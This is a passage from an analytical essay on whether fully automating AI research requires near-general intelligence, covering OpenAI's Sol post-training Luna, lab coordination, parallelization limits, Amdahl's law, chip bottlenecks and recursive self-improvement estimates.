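The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes OpenAI's best-known example of an agent running a training job. In July 2026, the company said that Sol had post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family. A researcher gave Sol a short prompt with few details, asking it to find the right training settings, choose suitable chips, start the training script and check that everything was running properly. Kathy Shi, a researcher at OpenAI, said that a team of senior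 researchers might previously have done this work.

Jason Liu, another employee, then explained that Sol hadn't devised the training recipe. Most of the settings came from Sol's own post-training, and Sol's task was to adapt them to Luna and run the job. Liu thought this would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks.

Saving about four weeks of skilled work is useful, but it isn't the same as designing a model's post-training. OpenAI tested Sol on a shortened version of PostTrainBench, where agents choose their own data and methods, and found that it often fell back on a narrow set of strategies. It couldn't yet reliably design and carry out complete recipes for different models and goals.

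OpenAI has also said very little about what happened in the Luna run. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card doesn't mention Sol's part in it. The launch post describes how researchers use Sol but doesn't mention the Luna run either, and OpenAI blacked out part of the prompt when it presented the result. It is impossible to tell how much Sol did on its own without knowing how often a person stepped in, whether earlier attempts had failed, and how Luna compared with a version that people had post-trained.

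Even so, the Luna run suggests how an AI could use tacit knowledge without understanding it. Sol started from settings that had already worked, much as some physicists started from a working laser. If OpenAI's engineers had chosen a value for a reason that nobody wrote down, Sol could benefit by keeping it. But a value that suited Sol may not suit Luna, and an agent that doesn't know why the value was chosen may not realise that it needs changing.

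### Is this a lack of experience or of general ability?

The physicists in Collins's study had plenty of general intelligence, but they couldn't build the laser until they had been in touch with someone who had already built one. Similarly, a brilliant lawyer who joined OpenAI wouldn't know how to rescue a diverging run. If an AI fails at this work, it may be because it lacks local experience, which a company could supply without making the AI more general. General intelligence also isn't necessary for some of this work. The recovery software for Llama 3 took over work from experienced engineers, though it couldn't do anything else.

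So AI research's reliance on tacit knowledge doesn't show that the field is AI-complete. It may even make it more plausible that AI research can be automated without near-general intelligence. Lawyers and nurses also depend on unwritten know-how, and AI companies have fewer records of theirs than of their own researchers'. If good records are enough for AI to learn it, tacit knowledge could delay the automation of those jobs more than the automation of AI research.

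Critics can answer that records won't be enough, because each increase in scale brings problems that the old records don't cover. Engineers manage by learning a new system quickly from a few incidents. An AI that could do the same would probably also learn quickly how a law firm or a factory works, without special training for either. That ability is a large part of near-general intelligence as defined here, so the critics would be right about this part of the research.

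Current training methods seem to need far more examples than people do. According to Deciphr AI's notes, a member of the GPT-4.5 team called humans "unbelievably data efficient" by comparison. That remark was about how models learn during training, though. A trained model can also pick up new facts by reading a log or a manual while it works, without needing thousands of examples.

The need for fast learning during a run also depends on the problem. Experience seems to have misled most of the engineers who voted on the cause of the GPT-4.5 bug. Someone found it by reading parts of the code that most users never reach, and an agent could do that kind of search on a much larger scale. Deciding whether to stop a run because of an ambiguous curve is different, since there may be no line of code to find and few similar cases to learn from. Researchers could measure the difference by putting an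 agent and a newly hired engineer on the same unfamiliar cluster and comparing how soon each could make such decisions without help.

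## Communication and coordination inside a laboratory

A frontier training run combines the work of many researchers, who must agree on what goes into it and who gets chips to test ideas beforehand. Critics count this communication among the broad range of abilities they say AI research requires.

### What the social work consists of

In the interview *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, described how the company divides its computing power. Each part of the research organisation, such as pre-training or reinforcement learning, has three to five large bets tied to the company's overall plan. OpenAI assigns big blocks of computing power to these bets and gives managers flexible pools for other projects they believe in. The interviewer had heard that Chen goes through about 300 projects every month or two.

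Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people, never received close to the fifth of the company's computing power it expected. According to Fortune's sources, managers routinely rejected the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budget meetings. The company's teams were competing over what it should work on, so better scheduling software probably wouldn't have solved the problem.

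Researchers also have to win over their colleagues. Chen said that a good researcher can convince others that an idea is promising and then get it into the main research plan. When a few people at OpenAI wanted to train models to reason before answering, others asked why they should bother when the existing method worked. It took senior researchers with strong convictions to persuade the company. Junior researchers can also change the plan if they bring hard evidence.

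In *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had just left OpenAI after about a year, describes a company with little central planning. When he arrived, he asked about the next quarter's research roadmap and was told there wasn't one. OpenAI had three or four prototypes of its coding agent, Codex, before it decided to push for a launch. He thinks the best research managers have a huge effect because they see how separate projects fit together and combine them in a bigger training run, but he says such managers are scarce. French-Owen worked on a product, so he saw model training mostly from the outside.

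Google had a similar problem on a larger scale. Jeff Dean, who co-leads its Gemini models, recalls in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* that the company was splitting its researchers and chips between separate efforts. He decided this was silly and that the researchers should build one model together.

Even a small project needs coordination. About 17 people built Codex in seven weeks, and French-Owen writes that hardly anyone needed direction but "we did need a decent amount of coordination". When the team needed experienced ChatGPT engineers, two joined the next day.

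### What would remain without people

Most of these tasks combine work that exists because researchers are separate people, work that any large project needs, and decisions that people may want to keep for themselves:

| Task | Because researchers are separate people | Needed in any large project | Decisions people may keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing chips | Lobbying and bargaining | Comparing what each experiment could add | How much to spend on safety |
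| Persuading colleagues | Winning trust, overcoming attachment to old plans | Judging the evidence for an idea | Which large bets to make |
| Merging results | Finding out what other teams are doing | Testing whether changes work together | Few |
| Reviewing | Teaching junior staff | Catching mistakes | Whether to trust the AI's work |
| Hiring | Recruiting, training, motivating | Matching workers to tasks | How large the laboratory should be |
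| Releasing a model | Getting teams to agree on a date | Testing whether the model is ready | Whether to release it |

The last column doesn't depend on what AI can do. People may insist on approving every release even if an AI would decide better. Full automation only requires that no human is needed, so a laboratory could meet the definition while its managers still approved releases, though waiting for them would slow it down.

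### Does coordination require general ability?

Critics can make a strong case that this work, as humans do it, depends on understanding people. To persuade a colleague, a researcher has to work out what the colleague knows, what would change their mind, and whether their doubts come from evidence or from attachment to another project. Chen says that even OpenAI usually needs six months to a year to tell which new researchers will do best, and that managers develop an intuition for this by working with many people. Sales staff, teachers and managers in other fields depend on the same understanding, so an AI that had it could do much more than AI research.

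One counterargument is that a laboratory run by AI would have little need for the communication and coordination that human laboratories require. In an essay for Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that copies of a model can start with identical weights and the same background information, and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. They also presumably won't leave to found a competitor.

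AI has already replaced some communication between colleagues. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. One said that 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude. Another said they relied on their team 80% less, but that the remaining 20% was crucial. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes an engineer at an established company who coordinated four agents that took over product analysis, specification and development from a software team. The engineer's instructions replaced many of the conversations the team's specialists would have had.

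These are individual cases, and about half of Anthropic's interviewees reported no change in how they worked with colleagues. Their answers weren't anonymous, and people with strong views on Claude may have been more likely to respond. The survey also predates today's models. Still, it suggests that much of the communication in a laboratory is getting information from someone who has it, which an AI can do without much insight into people.

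Anthropic's staff kept making design decisions themselves when those decisions depended on taste or on knowing the organisation. One employee expected people to spend more time reaching consensus while AI did the implementation. But if AI replaced those people too, the AI workers might not need to reach consensus in the same way.

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Zhou and colleagues' four agents had this problem when they all chose the same training data. Trammell suggests that one Einstein and one Bohr may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins would have. At OpenAI, a minority argued for reasoning models while most of the company was content with what it had. If every worker had shared the majority's judgment, nobody would have argued for reasoning models.

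Trammell expects that companies will eventually be able to make AI workers more varied than people. More varied workers would probably have more disagreements to settle, but they could do so by running experiments and comparing the results. This takes good research judgment, which is itself difficult, but little understanding of human feelings.

### Why more workers may not mean faster progress

Even perfect communication wouldn't let a laboratory use unlimited numbers of AI researchers. Trammell starts by contrasting research with manufacturing. A company can make twice as many cars by doubling its factories, workers and materials, but a laboratory that doubles its researchers may only discover the same algorithm twice, which is no more useful than discovering it once.

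Extra researchers help only if the laboratory can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Trammell calls the tools and methods for this "parallelization technology". Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, this technology or the supply of researchers and chips. Most economic models of automated research leave out parallelization technology, and in them more research effort always brings faster progress.

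Suppose that a laboratory will start a large training run in 30 days. Its agents have ten days to look for improvements to the training recipe, and the laboratory has the other 20 to combine what they find. Fifty improvements are within reach. Each agent finds one of them at random, without knowing what the others are doing. An agent has a 98% chance of missing any particular improvement, so N agents will on average find this many different ones:

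50 × (1 − 0.98^N)

The laboratory can't add all the changes to the recipe at once, because two changes that each help may interfere with each other. Instead, it adds one at a time and runs a one-day test to check that the change still helps on top of the earlier ones, so it has time to test 20.

| Agents | Different improvements found | Improvements in the training run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
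| 100 | 43 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 20 |

Increasing the number of agents from 10 to 100 more than doubles the number of improvements in the run. Increasing it to 1,000 adds no further improvements, although the laboratory can choose its 20 improvements from a slightly longer list.

Fifty agents can find all 50 improvements if they share their records and each looks for something different, whereas without sharing it takes about 200 agents to find 49. So the reply about shared records is right that copies can avoid a lot of wasted work, but the training run still includes only 20 improvements.

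In this example, testing changes in batches of five would help more than adding 900 agents. The laboratory could add all 50 changes in ten days if no batch failed. If one did, the laboratory would have to work out which changes caused the failure. It couldn't avoid this problem by testing every combination at once, because 50 changes can be combined in more than a quadrillion ways.

Some work also has to happen in order. Each step of a training run starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a laboratory can't finish a two-month run in a day by hiring more researchers or starting more copies of an AI researcher. Faster chips could shorten the run, but somebody has to develop them first.

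Trammell distinguishes three possible outcomes once AI does all the research:

- The means of working in parallel improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows. Progress then accelerates as the usual models predict.
- They improve more slowly than that, but faster than the technology the research is meant to advance. Progress still accelerates, only less sharply.
- They improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Progress may be faster than before, but it doesn't keep accelerating.

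Nobody knows which is most likely, because researchers have barely studied how quickly these means improve. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers and equipment has usually been the tighter limit. That could change if the number of AI workers grew from thousands to millions within a few years.

This argument is a reason to doubt the size of the speed-up from automated research, but not to think that the research requires general intelligence. The date of general AI also depends more on when AI takes over the research than on the size of the speed-up.

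### How well teams of agents work

Teams of agents can already beat single agents on some research and engineering tasks. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) tested teams whose members worked on separate branches of the code and merged their changes, as human programmers do. On PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published AI research, working in teams raised Claude 4.5's score from 57.2% to 63.3% and MiniMax 2.5's from 10.5% to 36.1%. The teams also did better on a second benchmark, where Claude's score rose from 53.1% to 59.1%.

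Trying one agent first and calling in a team only if it failed cost almost as much as paying for both attempts separately. The final scores were close to those of a team that had started from scratch.

A team can also do worse than a single agent. *TeamBench* (2026) gives agents separate roles and limits what each can see or do. One task was to repair a project written in several programming languages, whose tools expected the files in different places. A single agent with full access spent most of its effort on the wrong part and scored 0.45 out of 1, and the team did better. On another task, a single agent found a shallow fix that partly worked, while the team did worse because it redid work. Across the benchmark, teams improved results when the agent doing the work did not know where to start and worsened them when it would have succeeded alone.

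Teams are often expensive as well. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared how much more text different kinds of team had to generate than a single agent to reach the same performance:

| Kind of team | Extra text generated |
|---|---|
| Agents work independently | 58% |
| Agents talk to one another | 263% |
| One agent coordinates the others | 285% |
| A coordinator, and agents also talk to one another | 515% |

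The most elaborate arrangement needed about six times as much text as one agent. The penalty was largest on tasks that required many tools, as AI research usually does. But more communication can improve results. On one set of workplace tasks, agents that talked to one another scored 0.664, while teams with a coordinator scored 0.621.

The computing that agents use matters in a laboratory because experiments need the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, and it can't keep growing at that rate for long without crowding out experiments.

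Larger teams face further limits. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), each coding agent stayed in direct contact with only about two to five others, and in one set of tests messaging stopped growing between 8 and 16 agents. Naming one agent as leader in its instructions didn't reliably help. Results also varied a lot between repeated runs with the same model, so a single comparison between a team and a lone agent may mean little. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which the benefit of adding agents levelled off or reversed. Researchers have blamed repeated work, too little variety and coordination overhead.

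Most of this evidence comes from small teams on software tasks, and it can't show what a million copies of an AI could do in a laboratory. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time and seeing at what group size extra agents stop helping. Researchers could then repeat the test with better coordination software to see how much that size changes.

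The speedrun would also provide a training signal, since a team that coordinated badly would get a slower time. A company could use such tasks to train agents to divide work, avoid repetition and merge their results. An agent trained this way might work very well with copies of itself but still be poor at managing people, who don't share its records and may have different goals.

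## How the tasks left to people limit overall progress

Suppose AI takes over coding, debugging and running experiments, while people still choose the problems and decide which results to trust. The laboratory's overall speedup then depends on how long the people's part takes. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about speeding up part of a process, gives a first estimate of that speedup.

### Amdahl's law

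If a project takes a researcher 100 days and AI can do 80 days' worth of the work ten times as fast, those 80 days shrink to 8. The researcher still needs 20 days for the rest, so the project takes 28 days instead of 100, which is about 3.6 times as fast.

In general, let p be the share of the work that AI takes over and s the number of times faster that AI does it. The people's share, 1 − p, takes as long as before, and AI's share now takes p/s. Adding the two gives the new duration as a fraction of the old one, so

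speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1 ÷ (1 − p). If 90% of the work is automated, the project can never go more than ten times faster, because the remaining ten days don't get shorter.

| Share automated | AI 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
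| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI is reasonably fast, automating more tasks speeds up overall progress more than making AI faster. If AI does 80% of the work at ten times human speed, overall progress is 3.6 times as fast as with people alone. Making AI ten times faster raises that to 4.8 times, while automating half of the remaining human work instead raises it to 5.3 times.

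The share p measures working time before automation, not the number of tasks, which makes the ceiling higher than one might expect. Owen's interviewees thought planning was extremely important but spent most of their time on engineering. If choosing and planning took only 5% of a researcher's time, automating everything else could in principle make research up to 20 times faster.

### When tasks can partly replace each other

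Amdahl's law treats the 20 days of human work as fixed, but a laboratory can partly choose how much human work a project needs. When coding takes almost no time, a team can substitute coding for judgment by building prototypes of ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to build.

In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. At zero, the inputs are perfect complements, like left and right shoes, and extra units of one are useless without the other. At any value below 1, the scarce input still limits total output.

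Overall progress also depends on what happens to the people whose work AI takes over. Suppose AI takes over the work of 90 people in a laboratory of 100 and produces as much of it as anyone wants, while the other ten do tasks that AI can't do. If the tasks are perfect complements and the 90 leave, the laboratory gets no faster, because the same ten people still do the remaining tasks at the same rate. If the 90 join the ten, the remaining tasks get ten times the staff and the laboratory goes ten times faster, which is the ceiling under Amdahl's law. In the 100-day project, the researcher's freed time went to the remaining tasks automatically, because the researcher could start the next project early.

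The general formula takes five steps:

1. Divide research into many tasks of equal weight, and let y be the output on one task. Total progress is (average of y^r)^(1/r), where r is negative. The further r is below zero, the more the worst-supplied tasks pull down the total. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r).
2. Before automation, people are spread evenly, so output is 1 on every task and total progress is 1.
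3. AI then makes output unlimited on a share p of the tasks. Because r is negative, y^r falls to zero there. With r = −1, for example, an output of 1,000 adds only 1/1,000 to the average.
4. Everyone moves to the remaining tasks, so output on each of them rises to 1/(1 − p).
5. The average is now (1 − p) × (1/(1 − p))^r, which simplifies to (1 − p)^(1 − r). Raising this to the power 1/r gives the gain:

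gain = (1 − p)^(1/r − 1)

| Share automated | Elasticity 0 (perfect complements) | Elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 8.5 | 25 |
| 90% | 10 | 22 | 100 |

With 90% of tasks automated and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the gain is 100-fold instead of 10-fold. One factor of ten comes from putting ten times as many people on the remaining tasks. The other comes from AI's surplus output, which makes up for some of the work people don't have time to do.

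That second factor requires a huge surplus of AI output. If AI increases output on each automated task only tenfold, then output on every task, human or automated, is ten times what it was, and the overall gain is tenfold at any elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in AI's output on the automated tasks makes the overall gain 53-fold, and a thousandfold increase makes it 92-fold.

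Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses a version of this model in which machines already account for part of the research budget. If that part is a third and the elasticity is 0.5, unlimited machine intelligence would make progress 225 times faster if applied to 90% of the tasks that people now do, but only four times faster if applied to 25% of them. Even with unlimited intelligence, AI would have to take over about half of those tasks to make progress ten times faster.

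Jones takes the value of 0.5 from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, where it was roughly the median. That study compared teams with different members, so it measured how well researchers make up for one another. AI may make up for a researcher better or worse than another researcher would.

Moving people is also harder than the formula implies. If only nine of the 90 former engineers are good at choosing research directions, the remaining tasks get 19 capable people instead of 100. The gain then falls from 10 to 1.9 for perfect complements, and from 100 to 19 at an elasticity of 0.5.

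### How much of the shortcut partial automation could keep

Even if a few tasks in AI research need general ability, a narrower AI could still make general AI arrive sooner by doing the rest. The earlier example assumed that such an AI would triple the pace of research from 2031. If it did 80% of the work ten times faster, research would go 3.6 times faster. The six years of progress left before 2037 would then take about 1.7 years, and general AI would arrive 4.3 years early.

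Forecasts that cover only full automation leave out the chance of a large acceleration before AI does all the research. METR (2026) made the same criticism of Anthropic's February risk report.

However, faster research doesn't speed up everything that makes AI better. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, cites estimates that each year better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third, while the computing power used for training grows four- to fivefold. That growth comes from buying more and better chips, which AI researchers can't do much to speed up.

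If research went 3.6 times faster while chips kept growing at 4.5 times a year, their combined progress would be about 2.1 times as fast as now. In the example, general AI would then arrive 3.1 years early instead of 4.3. That would still remove a large part of the six-year gap without AI having to do the hardest tasks.

### Chips as a second scarce input

More computing power improves AI directly, and researchers also need chips for experiments. In their Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett argue that waiting for more chips would stop any acceleration from software alone.

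One study of US manufacturing put the elasticity of substitution between labour and equipment at 0.7. By one calculation, if the same value applied to research, a software-only acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

An elasticity of 0.7 is more limiting here than the previous examples suggest, where 0.5 allowed a hundredfold gain. People can move to the tasks that AI leaves undone, but the chips are already in use, and reassigning engineers doesn't create more of them. With a fixed number of chips and unlimited research effort, the maximum gain is w^(1/r), where w is the chips' share of the research budget.

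One estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* is that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If chips account for the other two thirds, the ceilings are:

| Elasticity between research effort and chips | Most that research could speed up |
|---|---|
| 0 | Not at all |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 0.7 | 2.6 times |
| 0.9 | 38 times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

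Even without a ceiling, the gains can be modest. At an elasticity of exactly 1, a thousandfold increase in research effort would make research ten times faster.

So the answer depends almost entirely on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing, which nobody knows. Erdil and Barnett admit that the evidence is poor and that AI research may be an unusual case with an elasticity of 1 or more. They point out that, of the software fields they considered, AI has had the fastest growth in both experimental computing and software efficiency. But that isn't enough to determine how well one input replaces the other. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips, but their results were inconclusive.

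OpenAI's experience in August suggests that chips are at least in short supply. After the company restricted work on its Astra model, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI reports that researchers gave more chips to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

Eth and Davidson reply that research needs experiments, and that the number of experiments a chip can run isn't fixed. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed per experiment in the past. If AI researchers halved it, the same chips would run twice as many experiments and the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.7 would rise from 2.6 to 5.2. Further discoveries could raise it again. Eth and Davidson apply the same argument to training time, since each new generation of models may take months to train.

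This is a good reply as long as experiments that use little computing power tell researchers what they need to know. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with computing power. If the best discoveries only help in very large models, researchers have to test them at that scale, and a laboratory with a fixed number of chips may run out of discoveries it can use.

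Another possible explanation for that finding is that companies looked for algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have ever more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that make better use of the chips they have. Past data can't separate the two explanations, since computing power grew throughout the period.

A company could learn more by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and computing power, though this would be expensive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests a cheap alternative: asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

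### When the people's share is larger than it looked

Small errors in estimating how much time the remaining human tasks take can greatly change the ceiling on overall speedup. If a company thinks these tasks take 5% of the time and they actually take 10%, the ceiling under Amdahl's law is 10 times instead of 20. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and people free to move between tasks, the ceiling is 100 times instead of 400.

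Checking AI's work is easy to overlook when counting the tasks left to people, because much of this checking isn't needed until AI takes over the work. Suppose AI instantly does 90 days of a 100-day project, but people need one day to check every ten days' worth of that work. People then have 19 days of work instead of ten, and the project goes 5.3 times faster instead of ten times faster.

Human review became the constraint on Anthropic's code, and the company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web. Better automatic checks could replace some of this review, but only if people trust them.

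New tools can also create new human tasks. Jones mentions particle physics, where computers have transformed several key tasks but people still do a large share of the important ones. A laboratory that can run ten times as many experiments may have to answer new questions, such as how to combine hundreds of small improvements that interfere with one another.

People's share of the work can also turn out smaller than expected. Some coordination exists only because researchers are separate people, and it would disappear along with their jobs. AI can also take over tasks quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test called CORE-Bench, in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the test fifteen months later.

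Even judgment may not stay with people for long. When Anthropic compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers, models from 2025 did better half the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the result is a reason not to assume that people will always do as much of the research as they do now.

### What the laboratories have measured

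In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

If Claude did that 26% instantly and gave no help with anything else, the speed-up would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, by Amdahl's law. The true figure could be higher because Claude also helps with much of the other 74%, or lower because people have to spend some time supervising the work that Claude leads.

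Anthropic's August risk report describes its internal research as significantly faster because of AI, but the company doesn't think the pace has doubled yet, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Even if the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no human time, the other 74% would have to go about one and a half times as fast for the overall pace to double.

This is also compatible with Kwa's estimate for METR that each researcher at Anthropic has become more than twice as productive. Research depends on chips as well as researchers, and working faster doesn't increase the company's supply of chips.

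OpenAI reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This measures how long the agents ran, not how much useful work they did. An agent can spend a day on something a person would have done in an hour, or on something nobody needed.

OpenAI found that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. How much this slows research depends on how long the interventions took, which OpenAI doesn't report. If a six-hour task needs 20 minutes of a researcher's attention, the researcher can complete 18 such tasks in the time one used to take, but only two if each needs three hours.

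OpenAI's researchers use agents for every kind of research activity, but high-level planning makes up only a tiny part of what the agents write. The company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time and become the main bottleneck. It also says overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of agent use.

In ordinary software development, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. MIT Sloan described their study in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

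If AI made coding 2.8 times faster and changed nothing else, a 30% increase in releases would imply that coding had been about 36% of the work of producing a release, which is plausible. But the calculation assumes that the 180% increase in coding activity was all work that releases needed, and some of it may be code that people would not have bothered to write by hand. Releases may also contain more than they used to. The study wasn't about frontier AI research, where coding may take up more of the time, so it is better evidence that gaps between growth in coding activity and growth in output exist than of their size.

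Chan and colleagues propose measures that would fit the formulas better. Companies would record how researchers divide their time between tasks, how computing power is divided between uses, and how much research spending goes to chips and equipment instead of people. If researchers' time becomes concentrated in one activity, such as reviewing, that activity is probably holding back the rest. Coding benchmarks can't show this because they leave out most work other than coding.

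### Would faster research keep getting faster?

The speed-ups described so far happen once: a laboratory becomes 3.6 times faster and stays at that speed. Progress could also accelerate continuously if each improvement in AI sped up research enough to bring the next improvement sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* works out how strong this feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without any more people or chips.

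The economists measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. In past data, one more point on the index takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the economists assume that 15% more efficiency takes about 15% more research effort. Unless each point gained adds at least 15% to research effort, the next point will therefore take longer to gain.

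Current AI seems to fall short of this condition. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of about 9% per point. Meeting the condition would have required roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

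The economists think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. If AI has less than doubled the pace of Anthropic's research, the average gain over the same 16 points is less than 4.5% per point. But the effect of each point is probably growing, since the first language models didn't help with research at all and recent ones help a lot.

Two of the economists call their calculation very loose in a note published by METR (2026), and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A company that fails this test could still get much of the shortcut, because a one-off doubling or tripling of research speed is enough to bring general AI forward by years.

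An acceleration could also start and then stall. Suppose that half of the computation needed to train a model is due to the low-level code that runs on the chips and half to the model's architecture, and that AI is good at improving only the code. Even if AI eliminated the code's half, training would still need half as much computation as before. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to the results of research instead of the time research takes. Progress would surge while AI improved the code, then slow until AI or people found a better architecture.

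For the shortcut to work, the faster progress must also make AI better at other jobs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers a case in which it doesn't. AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms, and the improved algorithms make it better still at tasks that a program can score, such as coding and mathematics. It improves more slowly at most other work because the data needed to learn that work are scarce. The economists think this lopsided acceleration is more likely in the near term than a general one, but they note that a narrow system might discover how models can learn from far fewer examples, which would help with every kind of work.

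## Whether a system that automates AI research could do most other work

In their Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before any system can do everything a researcher does. This is roughly the reverse of the order that the shortcut requires.

### The premise behind the inference

Erdil and Barnett argue that an AI able to do all of a researcher's job could do most other jobs as well. They say AI still lacks skills that research requires, such as managing long projects and working with a team, and that lacking these skills also holds it back in other jobs.

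The inference from automating AI research to doing most other work depends on an unstated premise that abilities carry over from one job to another. People's abilities often do, so an engineer who has learned to plan and finish long projects will probably be better at long projects in another job too. But a company might train a model one job at a time. After practising on thousands of research projects, the model could be excellent at recognising when an experiment is likely to fail and still not recognise when a lawsuit is likely to fail. If models learn this way, the order in which AI takes over jobs depends on which jobs companies train them for, and research could come first.

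### Training for one job

In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), the AI researcher Daniel Paleka divides the history of language model training into three periods. At first, researchers trained a separate model for each task. Between about 2019 and 2023, they trained models on ever more text from the internet, and the models improved at nearly everything at once. Since then, companies have gone back to choosing which skills to train, using carefully selected data and practice tasks. Paleka expects less broad improvement from now on, because the skills that models still lack are more specialised and less related to one another.

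He also thinks every serious AI company is trying to automate its own work, AI research, and develops other skills in its models mainly to earn money or attract staff and investors. Companies can record what their researchers do at the keyboard and train models to imitate it. Other jobs would be automated later and more abruptly. For a year or two, public models would be worse at other work than they could be, because the companies' best people would be busy improving the models' research skills.

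But AI companies need a lot of money, and most of it is in work other than research. Erdil and Barnett point out that the US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so they expect training AI for ordinary office work to be more profitable. OpenAI now does a good deal of this training. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the company trained its November models to follow the templates professionals use for slides, spreadsheets and documents, and offers a version of Astra for lawyers. Paleka was writing in 2025, when he considered coding agents practically the only competent ones. If companies keep training AI for both research and office work, it may become able to do both at about the same time.

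Research also has the advantage of tolerating more errors than some other work, whatever companies aim for. A laboratory can benefit from an AI that has nine bad ideas for every good one, as long as it can test them cheaply, whereas a surgeon or an accountant has to get nearly every case right. An AI that is sometimes brilliant but often wrong could therefore be useful in research first. This advantage is smaller for frontier training runs than for small experiments, because one mistake in a frontier run can waste weeks.

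Other jobs also have requirements that AI research lacks. Nursing requires a body, doctors and lawyers need licences, and much office work depends on a company's private files. All of these will slow AI's spread through the economy, but most don't count against the inference, which is about ability. An AI without a licence could still be able to do a lawyer's work.

Private files matter more, because an AI that has never seen how an insurance company settles claims may be unable to settle them. But a new employee hasn't seen it either and usually learns within months. The AI may mainly lack the ability to learn on the job, which is a general ability.

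### Routine research and specialised tools

Automating only the routine part of AI research might lead to general AI. In routine research, people find a skill that the current model lacks, collect or write practice tasks for it, and train the next model on them. This takes a fairly fixed set of skills, which companies could probably train into a model with today's methods. Inventing a new method, by contrast, may require mastering ideas that didn't exist when the company trained the model.

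A model that can do only the routine part of AI research could train one new skill after another into its successors, until they were general enough to do the inventive part too. The critics would then be right that full automation requires near-general intelligence, but automating the routine part would still provide much of the shortcut to building it.

The routine part currently takes a lot of labour. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Tom Reed, 2026) cites an account by Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks, in which one engineer spends a week fixing a single failure of a frontier model. At that rate, fixing 5,000 such failures would take one engineer about a century. Thousands of copies of an AI engineer could do it in weeks, but only if they could tell what good work looks like in each job.

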